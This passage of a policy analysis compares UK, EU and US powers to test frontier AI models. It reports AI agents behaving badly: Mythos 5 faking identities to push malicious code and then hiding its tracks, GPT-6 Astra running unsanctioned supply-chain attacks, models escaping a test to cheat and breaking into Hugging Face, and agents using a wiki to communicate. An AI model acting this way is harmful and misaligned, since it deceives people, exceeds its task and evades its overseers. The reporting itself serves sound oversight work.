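A future order might also cut off fewer users. While the controls were in force, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to let it collect users' citizenship and nationality. If it can identify foreign users, it could block them and keep serving Americans. That would spare American businesses another shutdown, but any American who wanted to misuse a dangerous model would still have access to it.

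## The UK AI Security Institute's access by agreement

The June export order also interrupted tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI has no legal power to demand a model and relies on agreements with developers, most of them American. In September 2026 the White House asked two of those developers to keep their new models from AISI until US officials had tested them.

### What the agreements provide

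AISI has published the outlines of its agreements with five developers:

- **Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere**, a Canadian company, have signed memoranda of understanding with the British government. AISI notes that all three include commitments to work with it.
- **Google DeepMind** has a research partnership with AISI that covers shared data, joint publications and work on monitoring models' written reasoning.
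- **Microsoft** agreed in May 2026 to collaborate on testing high-risk abilities and safeguards, and on making society more resilient to AI.

A memorandum of understanding records what the parties intend to do, and courts don't normally enforce it. If a company declines to submit a model, AISI can still test it after its public release, but only as any other customer could, with the safeguards on. AISI can't do this if the company supplies the model only to selected partners.

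AISI focuses on models that are likely to match or surpass the best existing ones. It began testing before release by early 2024, but testing under the agreements has no standard starting date. For example, AISI tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 before its release, but had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testing a snapshot gives the developer time to fix problems, though further training may change the model after the tests.

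Developers give AISI more than black-box access to a finished product. They let it switch off the classifiers that normally block hacking, and have let its staff attack the internal monitors meant to catch misbehaving AI agents. AISI publishes many of its findings itself, including some that embarrass Anthropic and OpenAI, so developers either cannot veto its reports or have chosen not to, although they may still influence the details. The UK government also uses the findings in its daily dealings with companies, national security partners and other countries, to help developers make "risk-aware deployment decisions", though the decision is still the developer's.

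AISI can offer developers expertise that few other governments have. Its budget is roughly $80 million a year, according to an ABC News comparison with its US counterpart. By May 2024, six months after its launch, it had more than 30 technical researchers, including some recruited from DeepMind and Oxford.

### Tests of OpenAI's newest models

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it on 3 September 2026. It wanted to see whether the model would attack outsiders when told only to complete a hacking exercise. The testers turned off the cyber classifiers and used other language models to simulate the whole environment, so no attack could reach a real target. Astra made supply-chain attacks, which target software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of the simulations, according to Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026). It created fake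 identities and pushed malicious code into simulated open-source projects. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra made such attacks more often than the earlier models GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

By contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) described Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of its own tests, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking problems and planted a forbidden shortcut in the surrounding test system. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the shortcut in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did.

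Both results can be correct, because a model that leaves one kind of forbidden target alone may still attack another. OpenAI cautioned that its result of zero was limited evidence about other tasks. The difference is a good argument for outside testing, since AISI tried a situation in which the newer model behaved worse.

It is harder to show that AISI's test changed the product. OpenAI added safeguards before the launch, including monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever Astra uses tools. But it attributed its stricter precautions to Astra's hacking ability and to its models' earlier break-in at Hugging Face. The public learned of AISI's result on 28 September, 25 days after the release.

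AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (1 December 2026) describes a harder exercise called Zero Energy. It simulates a company network whose design has passed a security review and which has no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke in, though the testers had disabled the cyber safeguards used in the public versions.

### The July incident

Giving testers a model without its filters also creates risks. On 28 July 2026 AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They found that AI agents had been acting against real people and organisations since 25 July.

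The agents were supposed to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI had given them access to the open internet so that they could download tools, and had turned off the developers' cyber classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives these figures for the 122 runs:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
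| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

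Mythos 5 acted outside its task in about a fifth of its runs, but this rate is a poor estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the challenge appear impossible to solve within the task. Yet Mythos 5 sometimes went beyond its task even when it had what it needed to solve the challenge as intended.

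In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in a simulated environment to test whether the model acted as it did because it thought the people were part of the simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

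AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, told GitHub, which hosted the project, and published an account. It admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved, and that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. It has since been adding network controls and live monitoring. The incident gives developers a legitimate reason to ask how AISI will contain their next model, but they cannot easily claim to run tests more safely, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests had also led to break-ins at real organisations.

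### Washington asks developers to wait

In early September Anthropic introduced Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access, although the American nonprofit METR could test it. Kelly reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026) that the company had never before left AISI out of its pre-release tests. In its announcement, Anthropic limited the model to a set of American organisations and promised to work with the US government on including international partners.

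Anthropic did not explain why it had excluded AISI. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) notes that the company had not linked the decision to AISI's findings in July. A more likely explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. According to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026), a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. By then Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month, according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026).

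A senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before developers shared the models with partners. The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". Securing one's own networks first is a sensible precaution when a model is good at hacking. But AISI was not asking to release the model, and its testers might have found dangers that the Americans missed. Even a request that AISI go second can exclude it from pre-release testing if the US review lasts until the launch.

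AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have Anthropic's model. The institute had no legal remedy, because neither Anthropic nor the White House had broken an enforceable promise. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied Washington instead. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request.

Accounts of the reversal differ. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that AISI's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had been reinstated. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, reports only that developers can now share models without offending the administration, which does not oblige them to do so.

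For the December report, AISI had access to GPT-6.2 Astra with safeguards disabled, which shows that OpenAI cooperated and gave it privileged access. It does not show that testing began before the model's release. The evidence that AISI has renewed access to Anthropic's unreleased models is still the Telegraph's report. AISI had already been testing Mythos 5, the subject of its October study, in July.

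### Should AISI have a legal right to test?

Supporters of voluntary access can point out that companies already switch off classifiers and expose their internal monitors to AISI's testers, whom they trust and consider competent. A statute would have to define which models it covers, which version the testers receive and how long they may keep it, and a reluctant company could supply only that. When a new kind of test becomes necessary, officials can also revise an agreement more quickly than Parliament can amend a law.

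Lobbying was also quick in this case. The US government reportedly changed course 17 days after Politico revealed the request. If a British regulator had needed to sue for access, it might have received Mythos 5.1 long after a more capable model had replaced it.

The argument for a legal right is that AISI lost access without being found to have done anything wrong, and regained it through private talks on unpublished terms. The next minister may have less influence in Washington. A legal right would also remove any incentive for AISI to soften its findings. A law need not end the voluntary arrangements, because Parliament could set a minimum level of access and let companies offer more. It might still damage those arrangements, which is part of what worries Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary.

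The government has not proposed such a right. In October Narayan was preparing to argue that AI companies must strengthen their security and cannot be left to regulate themselves. But according to Butcher, Narayan's planned amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would tighten the requirements for operators of critical national infrastructure to report AI-related security breaches. A power company might therefore have to report an attack by an AI agent, but the agent's developer could still refuse to let AISI test it. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has promised to pursue common international standards during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

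Even a strong testing law would have trouble with a developer whose own government objects. How much it could achieve depends on what Washington does and where the developer sells the model:

| Situation | What a British testing duty could achieve |
|---|---|
| Washington informally asks the developer to wait | It gives the developer a legal reason to decline, if it wants to sell in Britain |
| Washington forbids sharing the model, for example through export controls | Britain can keep the model off its market, but probably cannot obtain it |
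| The developer supplies the model only to American organisations | Very little, because there are no British sales to restrict |

The law would have been most useful against the September request, which had no published legal force. OpenAI could have told the White House that waiting would delay its British launch, and the administration would have had to weigh its request against an American company's sales. The advantage is modest because a developer that depends on the administration's goodwill may accept losing some British revenue for a few weeks.

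If a formal US order barred access, the law would mostly hurt British customers. Lutnick's June letter threatened criminal penalties for giving foreigners access, and a British fine is unlikely to persuade an American executive to risk prosecution at home. A duty based on British sales would not have covered Mythos 5.1. Parliament could instead base the duty on a company's presence in Britain. That would give it more influence over Google DeepMind, which is based in London, but it might encourage other developers to keep their staff elsewhere.

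### The Paris Call

An international agreement could reduce this conflict if the developer's own government joined it. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

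The phrase "where appropriate" would have let Anthropic do what it did with Mythos 5.1. The company could have pointed to METR as its outside tester, or argued that sharing the model with AISI before the US review was inappropriate. AISI's agreements are at least with a particular institute, which can notice and say publicly that it has not received a model. The promise of shared alerts may be more useful, because an agent that invents identities to deceive a software maintainer in one country can do the same in another. The United States did not sign, so the Call does not commit the US government to letting American developers share their models. Google, one of AISI's main partners, is also absent.

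## The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models

AISI has to ask developers for access to their models, but the European Commission can order a company to provide it and fine the company if it refuses. The Commission has had these powers under the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office supervises the companies that build general-purpose models.

The Act requires any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, to keep technical documentation, respect EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", must also assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but for the first year the AI Office could only talk to companies informally, as Lawfare's *How Much Power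 Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains.

A voluntary Code of Practice describes in more detail how to meet these duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the companies that have signed it. A company that hasn't signed must still obey the Act and can choose another way of doing so.

### Four powers, from questions to fines

| Power | When the Commission can use it | The company's main rights |
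|---|---|---|
| Request information (Article 91) | To check whether the company complies with the Act | A written purpose, legal basis and deadline |
| Evaluate a model and demand access (Article 92) | If the information is insufficient to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk | Written reasons and a deadline; a chance to object to outside experts |
| Require fixes, restrict, withdraw or recall (Article 93) | Where "necessary and appropriate", with a further condition for some fixes | Reasons and a hearing, except in urgent cases |
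| Fine (Article 101) | If the company intentionally or negligently breaks the Act or disobeys one of the other three powers | Preliminary findings, at least 21 days to answer, access to the file and court review |

Before using any of the first three powers, the AI Office can hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue with the company, but it doesn't have to.

Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documents that the Act makes companies keep, and any other information it needs to check compliance. Its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts can also ask it to send a request. A company's lawyers may answer, but the company remains responsible if the answer is incomplete or misleading. Euractiv's *EU Asks AI Developers to Detail Their Safety Practices* (2026) describes a second request as the next step if a company ignores the first, with a fine after that. Article 101 doesn't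 require the second request, so it appears to be a courtesy.

Under Article 92, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before evaluating a model. It can then test the model itself or appoint outside experts. The AI Office can investigate a systemic risk with or without an alert from the Scientific Panel.

Article 92 mentions access through an API and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Source code is less useful than it sounds, because testers who have the program but not the weights cannot run the model. The Commission listed much deeper forms of access in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August. Its testers may ask for:

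- the weights
- the computers that host the model
- the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while it is running
- any level of access that the company gives its own employees

The last item would include a version without safeguards if the company's staff can use one. With the weights, testers could also fine-tune the model. This level of access is close to the "white-box" level that Charnock and colleagues propose, and the Chinese standard doesn't call for anything comparable. However, the Commission can ask only for access that suits the evaluation's purpose, so a company could argue that testers who want to know how a chatbot answers the public don't need its weights.

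The Commission can also require the company to switch off any logging that would record the tests. This has the same aim as Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot, but without that pilot's cryptographic checks, the Commission would have to verify that the company had stopped logging.

When appointing outside experts, the Commission must consider whether they have had contracts with the developer or its competitors in at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically exclude an expert. But the most experienced evaluators often have agreements with developers, so the Commission may have to choose between experience and independence.

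Under Article 93, the Commission can order measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", but the article does not set this condition for restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. Read literally, the article requires more evidence to order a better filter than to remove the model from the market. In practice, a recall without an evaluation would be hard to defend as "necessary and appropriate", especially if a better filter would have been enough.

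A company can avoid an order by offering to reduce the risk itself. The Commission may then make the offer binding and close the matter. If the two sides don't agree, a recital in the Act (reproduced in Springlex, 2024) gives the company the procedural rights in the EU's general rules on market surveillance. Those rules require officials to give reasons and normally allow the company at least ten working days to reply.

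The Commission's July regulation lets it act faster by imposing interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market. It can do this if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding that the company has broken the Act, meaning that the evidence looks sufficient at first sight. A company might challenge this power in court, because the Act authorised the Commission to write "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for fines, which arguably does not cover a ban on selling a model.

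**Fines.** Under Article 101, the maximum is 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Suppose a developer had a turnover of €20 billion:

- 3% of €20 billion is €600 million.
- €600 million is more than €15 million, so the maximum fine is €600 million.

The €15 million figure matters only if turnover is below €500 million. For a start-up with a turnover of €50 million, it would be 30% of annual revenue. For a large company, 3% is about 11 days' revenue, so a developer might risk the fine if launching a model early were worth more. A recall could cost much more because the developer would lose European sales of the model for as long as the order lasted.

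The Commission must set the fine according to the nature, gravity and duration of the offence, and take into account the company's commitments under the Code. It first sends the company its preliminary findings, and the company has at least 21 days to reply in up to 50 pages. The company's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the unredacted file. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Anthropic had no comparable procedure when the US export order cut off its foreign users in June.

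### Can the Commission test a model before release?

Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission can evaluate models before their release. The Act gives this claim only limited support. Huxiu's *EU Issues First Information Requests on General-Purpose AI Models* (2026), a legal commentary, points to three definitions:

1. A general-purpose AI model does not include a model used for research, development or prototyping before it is placed on the market.
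2. A provider is a company that places a model on the market under its own name or trademark.
3. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for the first time for distribution or use in the EU.

The access power applies to a provider's general-purpose AI model. On a plain reading, it therefore does not cover a model that only the developer's researchers use, or a finished model that the developer sells in the United States but has not yet offered in Europe. If a developer launched a model in America on 1 March and in Europe on 1 June, the Commission's clear right to test it would begin three months after the American launch.

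There are two good arguments that the Commission's authority begins before a model is launched. Companies must notify the Commission once they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, so the Act does apply to some models before launch. The July regulation also lets the Commission prevent a model from reaching the market, which would make little sense if its authority began only once the model was on sale. But the duty to notify does not require companies to let officials test a model, and the Commission needs apparent evidence of an infringement to block a launch.

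The Commission can probably demand some information before a launch, and it may be able to stop one. Its right to test an unreleased model is doubtful, and no court has settled the question. A company that plans a European launch may still agree to early tests, because the Commission could demand the same access once the model launched.

### The first four months of enforcement

European testers first got access to Anthropic's Mythos through negotiation. Anthropic offered it to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, before the Commission could compel access, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said at the time that such access would become mandatory in August where necessary. *EU Threatens AI Providers with Model Recall* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that ENISA was testing both Mythos 5 and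 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September. OpenAI had released Astra a week earlier, so at least some of this testing took place after its release.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026) by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies before the regulator. Huxiu's summary dates the requests to 29 August, but Virkkunen had told Euractiv by 26 August that they had gone out that week.

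The requests covered two subjects. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules, while a smaller number of developers received questions about safety. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how these developers:

- prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model
- decide how much access to give outside evaluators
- respond to safety recommendations from outsiders
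- monitor how people use a model after its release

The second question could be especially useful, because the Commission can demand the details from each company and compare them. Charnock and colleagues, who studied the same subject, had to rely on what companies and evaluators chose to disclose.

It is less certain when OpenAI and Anthropic received formal requests. In September the Commission would not confirm that either company had received one, and Agence Europe reported that most of the requests had gone to companies that were not yet in informal talks with the AI Office. In October Euronews reported that the AI Office had sent requests to both, after deciding that the documents they had supplied voluntarily were insufficient. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, repeats that report without verifying it. Virkkunen confirmed on 9 October that the first requests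 went to providers of the most advanced models but did not name them.

The Commission's public tone also hardened. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier told AI companies to "get their house in order" and warned that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen considers it new for the Commission to mention recalls in connection with specific incidents. On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of models, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*.

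No formal evaluation under Article 92 and no fine had become public by early December. An evaluation could be under way, since Article 92 does not require the Commission to announce one. ENISA's tests of Mythos began with Anthropic's offer, so they are not evidence that the Commission has used its power to compel access. The lack of fines after four months is unsurprising, because the Commission must first gather evidence, send its findings and wait for a reply.

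### What the law adds after a break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model. The models escaped from the test environment through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Stan (2026) writes in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that they did this to cheat on the test. They spent about four days inside Hugging Face's systems. Arnold and Llerena (2026) recount in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without identifying the attacker, and that OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible.

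*EU AI Regulation Enters the Stage of Substantive Enforcement* (Gao, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who had helped to steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post. But *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* quotes a Commission official who said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations, had told the Commission privately before the incidents became public. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) also write in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI informed the AI Office. Benifei may not have known about a confidential notice. However, the official's phrase "before they become public" could mean before Hugging Face's announcement or only before OpenAI's, five days later. That gap matters when other companies may need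 to check their own systems.

Even if Benifei was right about the blog post, the law lets the Commission ask OpenAI about anything the post left out and fine the company for a misleading answer. Virkkunen's staff have asked developers whether their models run in environments they cannot break out of. The staff could also pursue outside experts' finding, reported by Huxiu, that OpenAI's staff had noticed unusual communications by its models in May but let the training continue.

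The Act also requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The definition of a serious incident includes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure (DLA Piper, 2025). The Code adds deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

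OpenAI could argue that it had no duty to report the break-in. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* (2026) notes that the reporting duty applies once a model is on the market, and that OpenAI attributed the attack mainly to a model it never released. The duty is easier to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI launched a week before Hugging Face's announcement. Bastians and Herbosch conclude that this incident was reportable but future ones may not be.

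The exemption for research and testing raises a similar problem. It doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) reports that nobody is sure how this applies to a model that escapes from a supposedly closed test. The Commission could argue that the test became a real-world one when the models reached Hugging Face's live systems. OpenAI could reply that it never intended to test them there. The Commission's reading protects victims better, because they suffer the same damage whatever the developer intended.

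Two other incidents expose a weakness in the reporting duty that a clearer exemption would not fix. On 11 September independent researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a public library of software, in May. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI Failed to Report a Security Incident* (2026) that OpenAI had not filed a formal report a week later. The company said that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim of attempted hacking. If OpenAI did not recognise an attack, or did not consider it serious, it was unlikely to file a report under a duty that covers serious incidents.

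In the other case, OpenAI's agents used a German-language wiki from the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported this to the AI Office, but the Commission had told Reuters on 7 September that the company had filed a report. The Commission's direct confirmation is better evidence, although Regnier would not disclose when the report arrived. Nothing was stolen from the wiki and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, so it is unclear which of the Code's deadlines applied, if any. A regulator would still want to know that agents had taken over a website to communicate, as an early warning.

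The AI Office therefore needs ways to learn about incidents without depending on the developer's judgement. It has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, and complaint tools for the public and for companies that build on general-purpose models. An employee who sees strange messages between agents can now tell the AI Office directly, even if managers decide the incident is too minor to report.

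### Staff, standards and companies' ways out

Stan put the AI Office's evaluation unit at 36 people shortly before enforcement began. Virkkunen had earlier counted 40 of the office's 140 staff as working on AI safety. As a rough comparison, METR's study at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. If all 36 people worked only on testing, the unit could run 14 such studies at once, which is more than enough for the handful of companies at the frontier. But it also has to read companies' answers, follow up incidents and prepare cases that would survive in court.

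To supplement its own expertise, the Commission can appoint outside evaluators, consult the Scientific Panel and get technical help from ENISA. The AI Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Outside experts would help more with a long evaluation than in the first hours after a break-in, when officials have to decide quickly whether it justifies emergency measures.

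Reliance on a voluntary Code is a less serious weakness than it may appear, because the Act's duties bind every provider. Mätzler reports that the AI Office expects companies either to sign the Code or to meet its three chapters in another way. The Commission prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, and reserves its formal powers for cases where these fail. This saves time if companies cooperate, but it makes the Commission's work harder for outsiders to judge, since a problem that a company fixes after a private meeting leads to no public decision.

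The vague standard for judging a model is a bigger difficulty. If testers found that a model broke into a simulated company network in three of ten attempts, the Commission would have to argue that the result creates "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". China's filing standard has a numerical pass mark, though not for hacking, and the US government has a classified threshold. The EU wording lets officials consider safeguards and how easily attackers could get the model, which a single score would miss. But a company cannot know in advance which result would trigger an order, and it would probably dispute the Commission's interpretation in court.

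US pressure could also limit what the Commission obtains. A request to wait, like the White House's in September, would be less of an obstacle for the Commission than for AISI, because a company can answer that European law requires it to give access to a model it sells in Europe. A formal US export ban would be as hard for the Commission to overcome as for Britain, since a developer would probably accept a European fine rather than risk prosecution at home.

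A developer can also avoid the duty to give access by not offering the model in Europe. Withholding a popular chatbot would mean losing many paying customers, but withholding a restricted model like Mythos 5.1 would cost much less. The Commission's access power is therefore weakest for models that developers consider too dangerous for general sale. European officials may want to test those models most, since an agent in an American laboratory can still attack a European company.

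The Act gives the Commission no powers over a model it does not cover, even if it is "fully enforced", as Regnier says. Lawmakers and legal experts are debating whether to amend it to cover risks from models that are still in testing, according to MLex. An amendment could require developers to report any test that affects outside systems, whether or not they plan to sell the model. The Commission would then have a clear right to be told about any future break-in, but it would still need the developer's cooperation to examine a model kept out of Europe.

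## US state laws and federal bills on frontier models

No American official has a legal power like the European Commission's to demand a model for testing. Congress has not passed a law on frontier models, so the binding US rules specific to them come from the states. Those rules mainly require developers to disclose information. Two federal proposals would let the government block a dangerous model. They differ over whether the commerce secretary or a judge should decide.

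### What California and New York require

California's governor signed *SB 53* in September 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December, after the legislature agreed to amend it. She thought the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments brought the act close to California's law.

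Both laws cover developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They place heavier duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if the model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage.

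| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services | Within 72 hours, to an office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Whistleblowers | Protects safety staff who report catastrophic dangers or violations | No section of its own; general employment law applies |
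| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, observed that the law formalises practices that leading developers already follow. The law also makes those practices enforceable, because a company can face a penalty for breaking its own published framework. But each company writes its own framework, so a developer can reduce its risk of a penalty by promising less. The fines are also small, since a $1 million fine equals about 26 minutes' revenue for a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion.

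The reporting duty may not cover some of the incidents that worried officials in 2026. New York requires developers to report a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, and California's law has the same condition. Developers may also have to report a model that deceives them to get around its controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI could therefore argue that it had no duty to report its models' break-in at Hugging Face, which injured nobody.

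Neither law lets officials test a model or stop its release. New York's legislature originally passed a stricter bill, which prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have let the state's attorney general read unredacted safety plans, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of state bills, finds that in other states too, modest laws that match industry practice have passed while the strictest proposals have failed.

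New York cannot penalise anyone under the RAISE Act until the act takes effect in January. In California, only the attorney general can sue for a penalty.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July with five cosponsors, including Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

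The bill's strictest duties apply to developers that, over the past three years, have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each must hire an outside evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department. The evaluator can see unredacted records, question staff and examine systems, and must report at least every six months. The evaluator's work also includes models used only by the company's own staff, which the EU's access power probably does not cover.

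The evaluator asks whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Under this standard, a model that might speed up cancer research could pass despite a danger that would be unacceptable in a less useful model. The evaluator would have to compare two uncertain predictions while being paid by a company with a stake in the result. Licensing is meant to counter that pressure. Commerce must revoke an evaluator's licence if it loses its independence, or if it approves models that turn out to be unsafe without having warned of the problem.

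Officials can read the evaluator's full reports and supporting material, and can order an extra assessment at any time. They still have no right under the bill to test the model themselves. If the evaluator finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can then act as follows:

1. **Provisional order.** On a preliminary judgement, the secretary can suspend or restrict a model for up to 45 days. The developer normally gets a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
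2. **Hearing.** The developer has ten days to request a hearing. Commerce must decide within 30 days of the request and must show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. **Final order.** After making a written finding, the secretary can extend the restriction for 90 days, and can renew it on fresh findings.
4. **Court review.** The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington.

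Disobeying an order can cost $10 million a day, and wilful violations can bring up to ten years in prison. The order also covers later models trained largely on the blocked model's outputs, so a developer could not evade it by distilling the model into a new one.

### Anthropic's draft

In June 2026 Anthropic published a policy framework proposing that governments be able to block dangerous AI deployments (The Next Web, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). It later gave a few congressional offices a draft bill based on the framework. Politico published the draft on 16 October, and safety advocates who had expected a stricter bill from the company attacked it.

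Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compares it with the FRONTIER Act:

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Commerce licenses them and sets minimum requirements | They certify themselves, and Commerce can never set standards for them |
| Government access | Full evaluation reports and supporting material; extra assessments on demand | Mainly through an evaluator that the developer chooses |
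| Standard for blocking | Imminent catastrophic risk | Imminent catastrophic risk, proved in court |
| Who decides | The commerce secretary, with court review later | A federal judge, after Commerce petitions |
| State laws | Overrides state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Does the same, and also stops states from suspending models over catastrophic risk |

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, expects unlicensed auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. This is a reasonable prediction, since a developer has little reason to hire the stricter of two auditors. Hashim also says the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in several ways, including its provisions on companies' security, models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research.

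### Could testers prove an imminent catastrophic risk in time?

According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The Commerce Department would need to make a detailed case separate from the evaluator's findings, and the judge would not have to defer to the department or the evaluator.

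Suppose a developer voluntarily gives government testers a model on 1 March, 30 days before its public launch. The testers suspect that it can take over a city's water treatment plant. Commerce would have to persuade the judge of four things:

| Claim | Evidence | Could testers have it by 31 March? |
|---|---|---|
| The model can carry out the attack | Repeated runs on a simulated plant, without safeguards | Probably |
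| Members of the public could make it do so | A jailbreak that works on the release version | Only if they are lucky |
| The attack would hurt more than 50 people or cost over $1 billion | Engineers' testimony about real plants, their alarms and their manual controls | Doubtful |
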